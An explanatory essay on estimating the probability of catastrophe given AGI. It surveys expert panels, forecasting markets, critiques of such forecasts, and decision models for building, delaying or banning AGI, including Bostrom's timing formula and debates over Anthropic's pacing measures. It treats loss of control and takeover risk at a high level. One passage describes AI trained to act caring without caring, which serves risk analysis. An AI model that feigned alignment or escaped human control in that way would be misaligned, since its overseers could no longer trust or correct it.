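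Assuming that such AI arrives therefore removes almost none of the disagreement. Dividing the medians gives conditional probabilities of about 0.13% and 23%. This calculation is rough, for the reason given at the start of this section, but no plausible correction would close a gap that large.

The deadline mattered much more. When FRI asked about a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, the medians were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned. The sceptics expected AI to take centuries to displace humans as the main force shaping the future, and doubted that even advanced AI could easily kill everyone. The two groups' estimates of P(doom|AGI) might be much closer with no deadline and a broader definition of doom.

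The most useful recent figures come from FRI's regular panel of experts, which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, introduced. In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the risk under two assumptions about progress by 2030. If progress is slow, AI is merely a capable assistant by then. If it is rapid, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks, which most definitions would count as AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity:

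| Catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The 10% is close to a conditional probability of catastrophe given AGI, with dates attached to both the condition and the outcome. The 2% covers worlds where progress is slow until 2030, which could still build AGI in 2040, so it is not the risk in a world without AGI. The fivefold difference compares AGI very soon with AGI later or never. As with conditional markets, it doesn't show what would happen if someone deliberately sped up progress.

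The experts on FRI's panel are less worried than those in its tournament were. The tournament's experts gave an unconditional 12% by 2100, while the panel's experts gave only 10% even with rapid progress. The coherence test doesn't apply across the two projects, because different experts answered, nearly four years apart. A single group could consistently hold both views only if slower progress were more dangerous.

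The panel's overall risk is also hard to reconstruct. An early report appeared to give probabilities of 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. *Introducing LEAP* records critics' objection that the experts had answered a different question, about what share of panellists would later choose each scenario as the closest match. An expert who was certain that AI in 2030 would fall exactly halfway between two scenarios might expect half the panel to choose each one, despite having no uncertainty about AI. Multiplying the 10% by 23% would therefore not give the risk from rapid progress. FRI corrected the wording.

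In the same 2026 survey, superforecasters gave a median 70% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62% for the experts and 35% for the public. Given rapid progress, the experts' median estimate of the risk of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 15%, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. Given slow progress, AI's share fell to about 30%.

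### Converting a Metaculus forecast

Few forecasting sites ask about catastrophe given AGI, so people sometimes calculate it from other questions. An entry in Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest, *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, started with two forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus. Forecasters there gave a 38% chance that the world's population would fall by at least 10% within some five-year period before 2100. If a global catastrophe occurred, they gave a 46% chance that AI would be the cause. Multiplying these gives an unconditional risk of 17%. The essay then took a 65% chance of AGI by 2070 from a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and divided:

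P(AI catastrophe by 2100|AGI by 2070) = 17% / 65% = 26%

Using the unrounded figure instead of 17% gives 27%. The division follows the definition of conditional probability, but the numerator should include only catastrophes in futures where AGI arrives by 2070. The 17% also includes catastrophes from weaker AI and from AGI that arrives between 2071 and 2100. If those made up 3 of the 17 percentage points, the correct answer would be 14% divided by 65%, or about 22%.

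The calculation also assumes that the Metaculus forecasters who produced the 17% would accept the 65%. If they gave AGI by 2070 a 90% chance, their risk of catastrophe given AGI would be only 19%. Combining one source's low probability of AGI with another's high estimate of overall risk can make AGI look more dangerous than either source believes. The essay gives Cotra's probability as more than 65%, so 26% is an upper limit as far as that figure is concerned.

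In an October 2024 copy of the second question, which belongs to Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series*, the forecast had fallen from 46% to 35%. With the other numbers unchanged, the result would be about 20% instead of 26%.

The 26% includes catastrophes that 90% of humanity could survive, so it is not a probability of doom. The essay estimates that 45% of AGI catastrophes would be unrecoverable, which reduces the figure to 11.7%. About half of that comes from losing control of AGI, and the rest from other routes, such as people using AI to make a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic worse. The essay says that 11.7% agrees well with Metaculus, whose forecasters gave a 68% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of people (17% × 68% = 12%). But only the 11.7% assumes AGI by 2070. Dividing the 12% by 65%, as the essay did earlier to condition on AGI, gives 18%, so the agreement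 comes from comparing a conditional probability with an unconditional one.

Estimates are much lower still when catastrophe is defined more strictly. Growiec and Prettner report that in March 2026 Metaculus forecasters put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with about 3 percentage points of that coming from AI. If all of the AI risk comes from AGI, and AGI has a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, the risk given AGI is about 3.3%.

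### Yudkowsky's market on how AGI could go well

Yudkowsky created the Manifold market *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, where people bet play money on what the reason for that outcome will be. "Okay" means that existing humans suffer no awful fate and that the future achieves at least 20% of the value it could have had. The second requirement is demanding enough that a pleasant future confined to Earth might fail it.

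The prices are conditional on an okay outcome, so they don't measure how likely that outcome is, and an optimist and a pessimist could agree on all of them. If an option is priced at 17%, someone who gives AGI a 10% chance of going well should put the overall chance of that option at 1.7%.

Some of the options describe ways to avoid or postpone AGI. In one, governments prevent powerful AGI for long enough that people can enhance human intelligence or find another way out of danger. In others, humanity delays AI until researchers solve alignment, or civilisation collapses and a wiser one rises. The remaining options mostly concern what happens once AGI exists or is close. For example, alignment may be easier than Yudkowsky thinks, or AI may successfully do the alignment research itself.

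Two saved copies of the market give different prices. The table groups the options by their relation to AGI's arrival.

| Reason for the okay outcome | Copy saved December 2025 | Copy saved March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People prevent powerful AGI | 1.3% | 7% |
| AGI comes later, to a better-prepared world | 6% | 7% |
| Early AI helps people solve alignment or slow down | 5% | 5% |
| Humanity survives AGI in some other way | 76% | 69% |
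| Something else | 8% | 11% |

The December column sums to less than 100% because that copy omits the options with the lowest probabilities. In both copies, traders expected most okay outcomes to come from surviving AGI, and few from avoiding it. This partly follows from the question's wording. If people prevented AGI forever, AGI would not have had an okay outcome, so the first row fits the title only if AGI arrives eventually.

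The prices of individual options were much less stable than those of the groups. Yudkowsky's option E is that nobody aligns AGI, but its strange goals happen to produce a universe full of cheerful life and a good future for existing humans. Option E was priced at 33% in the December copy and 3% in the March copy. The March copy shows fewer traders, 559 compared with 585, so the 3% may be the older price. Either way, news about AGI does not easily explain an elevenfold difference.

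Thin trading is a better explanation. One trader commented that the prices were "very easy to move", and another described buying E from 1% up to 8%. Other traders have little incentive to correct a mistake, because the market closes in 2200. A trader who bets against an option priced at 3% when its probability is only 1% can expect to gain about 2%, perhaps decades from now. It can be more profitable to guess what other traders will soon pay, which one of them called a "keynesian beauty contest". The stories also overlap, so somebody must decide which one came true.

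Another trader objected that dead people cannot collect winnings. That would ruin a market on doom itself, but it matters less here because nearly every option describes a future in which existing humans survive. The exception is the option in which civilisation collapses before AGI, which counts as okay even if many people alive today die.

In the market's description, Yudkowsky warns about the reverse multiple-stage fallacy, since listing 15 stories can make a good outcome look too likely. Yudkowsky added a joke option in which the length of the list itself makes okay outcomes more likely, and traders priced it at 3% in the March copy. The bias shouldn't affect the total in this market, because the prices cover only okay outcomes. It could affect the split between groups, since survival after arrival has many more options than prevention or delay. It would be a mistake to conclude that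 doom is unlikely because so many stories have positive prices.

### Are the numbers too ungrounded to use?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argued that AGI is not a milestone, also think that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can base the risk of a car crash on millions of past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from physical laws. People who forecast extinction from AI have neither suitable past cases nor an established theory, so their estimates rest on personal judgement.

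A good record on other questions doesn't solve this. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 20 independent disasters a 1% chance and another gives each a 0.01% chance. Even if the first is right, there is an 82% chance that none of the disasters happens. The two records would then look almost equally good, although a hundredfold difference in the probability of extinction matters a great deal.

Answers can also depend heavily on how the question is asked. AI Impacts describes an experiment in which the forecasting researcher Ezra Karger and colleagues gave people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked for extinction risks in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than those to the usual question. AI Impacts replies that someone who meant 0.0001% would more naturally write 0% or 1% than 5%, and that researchers who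 have thought a lot about smarter machines give similar or somewhat higher numbers. It also knows of no other experiment that found the effect. These are reasons to doubt that people who answered 5% meant one in millions, but they don't show that 5% is accurate.

AI Impacts mainly defends such surveys on the more modest ground that they disproved the claim that nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction. Governments must also decide whether to hurry or restrain AI, and any decision involves a guess about the danger, even if nobody writes it down. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept both points and still object to a government treating 5% as a measured accident rate. Narayanan doesn't reject forecasting in general, and he co-wrote Murphy and colleagues' paper on the expert panel.

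A forum critic objected to P(doom|AGI) in particular, and doubted that separating it from P(AGI) made either number more reliable. The critic argued that bookmakers and insurers lose money when their probabilities are wrong, whereas people who predict doom don't expect to survive if they are right, and many are asking for resources now. The critic would rather know how a particular development raises or lowers the risk than see someone adjust an arbitrary number.

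The critic is right that dividing a guess into two guesses adds no evidence, but one of the two is easier to check. Epoch AI compared its forecasters' predictions for 2025 with what happened, and found that the median forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. Forecasters can build a record on AI progress this way, but nobody can score a forecast of what AGI will do until it exists. When someone reports only P(doom), accurate forecasts of AI progress can lead readers to put too much trust in the forecast of what AGI will do.

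The objection also applies to low estimates, so a sceptic who rejects 20% because no such probability can be justified can't rely on 0.12% either. The critic would rather ask how a development changes the risk, which requires comparing what would happen with and without it. FRI's experts made a similar comparison when they put the risk by 2100 at 10% with rapid progress and 2% with slow progress. Most thought that rapid progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt, and a reader can assess that reason without trusting either number.

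## Which probability matters for which decision

Someone deciding how much to save for old age needs the unconditional probability of catastrophe before they retire, because a pension is useless to people who die before they can draw it, whether AGI, a weaker AI or a nuclear war kills them. In the opening example, 130 of 1,000 futures ended in doom. Even if all those disasters came before retirement, a saver would have an 87% chance of needing the money, leaving aside ordinary causes of death. Using the 20% risk given AGI would treat AGI as certain. The saver may have more reason to think about the 480 futures in which AGI arrives and goes well, since AGI might then make pensions unnecessary or investments far more valuable.

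A foundation that funds safety research needs P(AGI) too, along with an estimate of what its money would achieve:

Reduction in overall risk = P(AGI) × reduction in P(doom|AGI)

Suppose a research programme would lower P(doom|AGI) from 20% to 19%. If AGI has a 60% chance of arriving, the programme lowers the overall risk by 0.6 percentage points. If AGI has a 6% chance, it lowers the risk by only 0.06 points. The benefit depends on how much the research changes the conditional risk, not on how high that risk is, so a person who puts P(doom|AGI) at 99% and thinks research is hopeless has less reason to fund it than someone who says 10% and thinks research could halve it. The benefit is also smaller if AGI could arrive before the research is finished. If the programme takes ten years and two-thirds of the 60% chance falls within that time, the benefit drops from 0.6 points to 0.2.

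### Building, waiting and never building

P(AGI) drops out when the question is whether the world should build AGI, because the decision itself settles whether AGI arrives. What matters is how outcomes with AGI compare with outcomes without it. (Strictly, this calls for the risk if someone brings AGI about, which can differ from the risk given that AGI is observed to exist.)

In a simple comparison, a good future with AGI is worth 100 points and doom is worth 0. A future in which humanity survives without AGI is worth 60, because people forgo the cures and wealth AGI would have brought. Building now carries a 20% risk of doom. Waiting 20 years halves that risk to 10%, but it adds a 3% chance that another catastrophe destroys humanity first, and it lowers the value of the good future to 95 because many people die before it begins. If nobody ever builds AGI, other catastrophes have a 10% chance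 of destroying humanity. AGI that goes well prevents all of them.

| | Chance of survival | Value of surviving | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 80% | 100 | 80 |
| Wait 20 years | 97% × 90% = 87.3% | 95 | 83 |
| Never build | 90% | 60 | 54 |

Never building gives humanity the best chance of survival but the lowest expected value. If the risk from AGI were 60% now and 50% after the wait, never building would have the highest expected value, at 54 points, compared with 46 for waiting and 40 for building now. Building now beats never building as long as P(doom|AGI) is below 46%. That threshold falls to about 24% if life without AGI is worth 85 points, and rises to 64% if other catastrophes have a 40% chance of destroying humanity. Two people who both put P(doom|AGI) at 30% could therefore disagree about whether to build AGI.

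Waiting can lower or raise the total risk. In the table, it lowers the risk from 20% to about 13%. But if AGI carried a risk of only 2% now and 1% in 20 years, waiting would raise the total from 2% to about 4%, because of the 3% risk from other catastrophes. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* similarly concludes that delay tends to reduce total risk if AI is dangerous relative to everything else, and to increase it otherwise.

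In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even larger risks, so spreading safety techniques may not always help. For example, if a technique cut the danger from 50% to 20%, a government might launch an AGI it would otherwise have kept switched off.

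For a single company, P(AGI) matters again, because others may build AGI if the company does not. In the case where building now carries a 60% risk and never building is best for the world, a company might think there is a 90% chance that a rival will build AGI if it holds back, and that the rival's AGI would carry a 70% risk. Holding back is then worth 90% × 30 + 10% × 54, or about 32 points, compared with 40 for going ahead. Several companies could reason like this at once, each believing the others are more reckless. The calculation assumes that the company's own efforts don't make its rivals hurry.

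### Bostrom on when to launch

Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* makes this kind of comparison for people alive today. Bostrom likens building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the popular analogy with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing.

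In the simplest version of the argument, people would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. With it, they would face the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds for the rest of their lives, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, then launching it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, so when *x* is below about 97%.

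That figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%. The limit also applies only to extinction. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so an even higher chance of misalignment could be tolerable by this measure. Someone who counts a permanent loss of human control as doom can't use the 97% as a limit on P(doom|AGI).

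Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety research keeps reducing the risk. The wait that maximises life expectancy is:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the risk of launching today and *r* is the rate at which the risk falls. The annual death rates before and after a successful launch are *m*₀ (1/40) and *m*₁ (1/1,400). If the answer is negative, the best time to launch is now. Putting some illustrative values into the formula gives these waits:

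| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 2% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 20 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |
| *Launch once the risk reaches* | *54%* | *19%* | *3.4%* |

The percentages are proportional, so a 10% fall takes a risk of 50% to 45%. Each year of waiting makes the launch safer, but about 2.5% of people die before they can benefit. The best time to launch is when these two effects balance, and the last row shows that the risk at that point doesn't depend on the starting risk. Waiting achieves little if research is slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast.

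In more elaborate versions of the model, people should wait longer if they care less about the distant future or would refuse a coin flip between death and a doubled lifespan. People who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. Bostrom also expects safety research to speed up once AGI exists, because researchers can then test the real system and use it to help with the research. This explains the pause before deployment mentioned earlier, which often lasts months or a few years in the model.

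In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds this reasoning reckless. One of his objections is that the model counts only existing people, although Bostrom's earlier work emphasised the enormous number who could live in the future. Bostrom acknowledges this restriction and leaves the wider perspective for later work. Häggström replies that Bostrom is still responsible for choosing which analysis to publish first.

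If all that matters is whether humanity has a long future, ordinary deaths no longer count against waiting, because new people are born. Suppose other catastrophes have a 0.1% chance of ending that future each year, and AGI carries a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year. The best wait is then about 29 years instead of 8 months, and the risk at launch is 0.9% instead of 19%.

Häggström also doubts that the model represents existing people properly, because most would be appalled to accept a 95% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for a chance to live for a thousand years, and many care about future generations. Launching at 95% is optimal in Bostrom's simplest model, but only if further research would reduce the risk by less than about 0.06% a year. More generally, Häggström demands that a solid majority of the world's population give informed consent before anyone builds superintelligence.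 A ban would also bind people who had not agreed to it, including patients who might prefer the gamble, but later generations could still choose to build superintelligence.

Bostrom says the analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and he warns readers not to fixate on its specific numbers.

### Banning AGI

One response to a high P(doom|AGI) is to ban AGI. If P(doom|AGI) is 50% and a ban reduces the chance of AGI from 90% to 10%, the overall risk from AGI falls from 45% to 5%. A government that later considers lifting the ban still needs the 50% figure, because the 5% assumes the ban stays in place.

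In Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues against building AGI. On that path, a few private companies race each other with little regulation while tension between countries is high. Aguirre expects AGI to concentrate power, put many people out of work and make it hard to know what is true. Developers can train an AI to behave as if it cares about people, but they have no method for making it care. Aguirre compares such a system to a psychopath who knows how to act.

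Aguirre thinks obedient AGI would be dangerous too, because whoever controlled it would threaten everyone else. A race to build it can end in four ways: the competitors stop, one wins and prevents the others from continuing, a war destroys their ability to compete, or several reach superintelligence together. To win, a competitor would need enough power to disempower its rivals, some of which have nuclear weapons and would have strong reason to attack first. If several competitors reached superintelligence in a hurry, they would probably lose control of it. Aguirre therefore sees no plausible way for any human group to win. The argument about war depends on governments believing that AGI would give its owner decisive power. If they saw it as just another profitable technology, they would have little reason to risk a nuclear war over it.

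If the attempt to build AGI caused a catastrophic war before AGI existed, that war would not count towards P(doom|AGI). A government deciding whether to join the race therefore needs the probability of catastrophe given a *race*, which also includes disasters that happen before AGI exists.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei, whose company Anthropic would have to stop under a ban, gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and AI can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The benefits are personal for him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recounts that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

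The first reason is strong against a ban in one country, which might change who builds AGI without preventing it, but weaker against an enforceable worldwide ban. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, Lifland would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so probably requires an agreement with China. Amodei also favours coordination with China on safety, but is more confident about what careful development can achieve.

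Even a ban that governments could agree on might have serious drawbacks. Bostrom lists many in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Research might continue in secret or in less cooperative countries, or move into military projects exempted for national security. Chips might keep improving during the ban, so that AI advanced explosively once it ended. These are reasons to expect a higher P(doom|AGI) if AGI arrives despite the ban. Enforcement might also require a powerful global authority, which might become totalitarian. That would make a future without AGI worse, lowering the 60 points assigned to surviving without AGI in the earlier comparison.

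A temporary ban might also become permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who stands beside cold water and keeps deciding to go in later. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose a treaty with no end date, although Bostrom notes that they seem to want humanity to build superintelligence eventually. If so, their proposal belongs in the table's row for waiting, with a wait much longer than 20 years.

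### Changing when or how AGI arrives

Amodei argues that the danger from AI depends on how carefully people build it, so he rejects the idea that building it is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. On this view, P(doom|AGI) depends partly on decisions people have yet to make. Many current proposals would affect when or how AGI arrives but have little effect on whether it does. For example, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers reach a given level of AI capability.

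In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files a thief would need to copy the model. No safety incident had prompted the delay. Amodei considers six weeks very substantial when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

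In the AI Futures Project's model, the median effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive is only 2 to 3 days, because other research at the company continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. But the figure only measures timing. If the six weeks made it harder for a reckless rival to steal the company's AI model, they could lower P(doom|AGI) even if AGI arrived on the same day.

Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successors, and committed Anthropic to a 14-day version as an experiment. Lifland estimates that the longer wait, if companies applied it to every improvement from January 2027, would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Lifland's estimate for the 14-day wait is about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock,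 2026) used the same project's model and found similar delays for superintelligence, of 126 days with a 60-day wait and 37 days with a 14-day wait. Researchers would lose little time because they could keep using the previous AI model, which would be only slightly worse.

| Measure | Whether AGI arrives | When | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting worldwide ban | Much less likely | Later, if at all | Perhaps in secret |
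| Six-week training delay | Almost no change | Days later | Better security and alignment |
| 60- to 90-day waiting periods | Almost no change | Months later | More time to study each model |
| Independent evaluators inside companies | Almost no change | Little change | Outsiders can check safety work |

Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but none of the delays in the last three rows is nearly that long. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares Anthropic to a driver going 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström first likened Amodei's plan to slowing down to 50, but after reading the details thought 85 was closer, and believes the only safe choice is to stop. Slowing down would help if the driver could see the edge in time to brake, which for AI means developers would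 have to discover a danger during the extra months, while they could still respond to it.

### Resilience

Other researchers doubt that the speed of AI development should be the main concern. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think that people and organisations will change more slowly and so determine how fast that transformation happens. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that superintelligence will follow. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers written by AI agents, which suggests to them that AI cannot yet do open-ended research of this kind.

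Kapoor and colleagues criticise both those who rely on slowing AI down and those who want to protect existing institutions from it. Slowing down can buy time, but defending the status quo for its own sake can block improvements, such as self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They would reform institutions instead. Because they expect capable models to be widely available, they also want society to be able to withstand misuse and accidents that developers fail to prevent. They call this resilience the most neglected defence and see alignment as only one defence among several.

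Resilience can be worthwhile even for someone who thinks AGI is unlikely. Hospitals that can cope with an engineered pandemic, for instance, are useful whether or not AGI helped to design the pathogen. Suppose alignment research would lower P(doom|AGI) by 2 percentage points, while the same money spent on resilience would lower the risk of doom by 1 point with or without AGI. Alignment research would then lower the overall risk by 1.8 points if AGI has a 90% chance, but by only 0.2 points if it has a 10% chance. The two are equally good at 50%, and resilience is the better choice below that.

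This comparison assumes that resilience works as well against AGI as against other dangers. Someone who expects AGI to become a superintelligence that could overcome any resilience measure should count the benefit only in futures without AGI. If they put the chance of AGI at 90%, the resilience programme lowers the overall risk by 0.1 percentage points.
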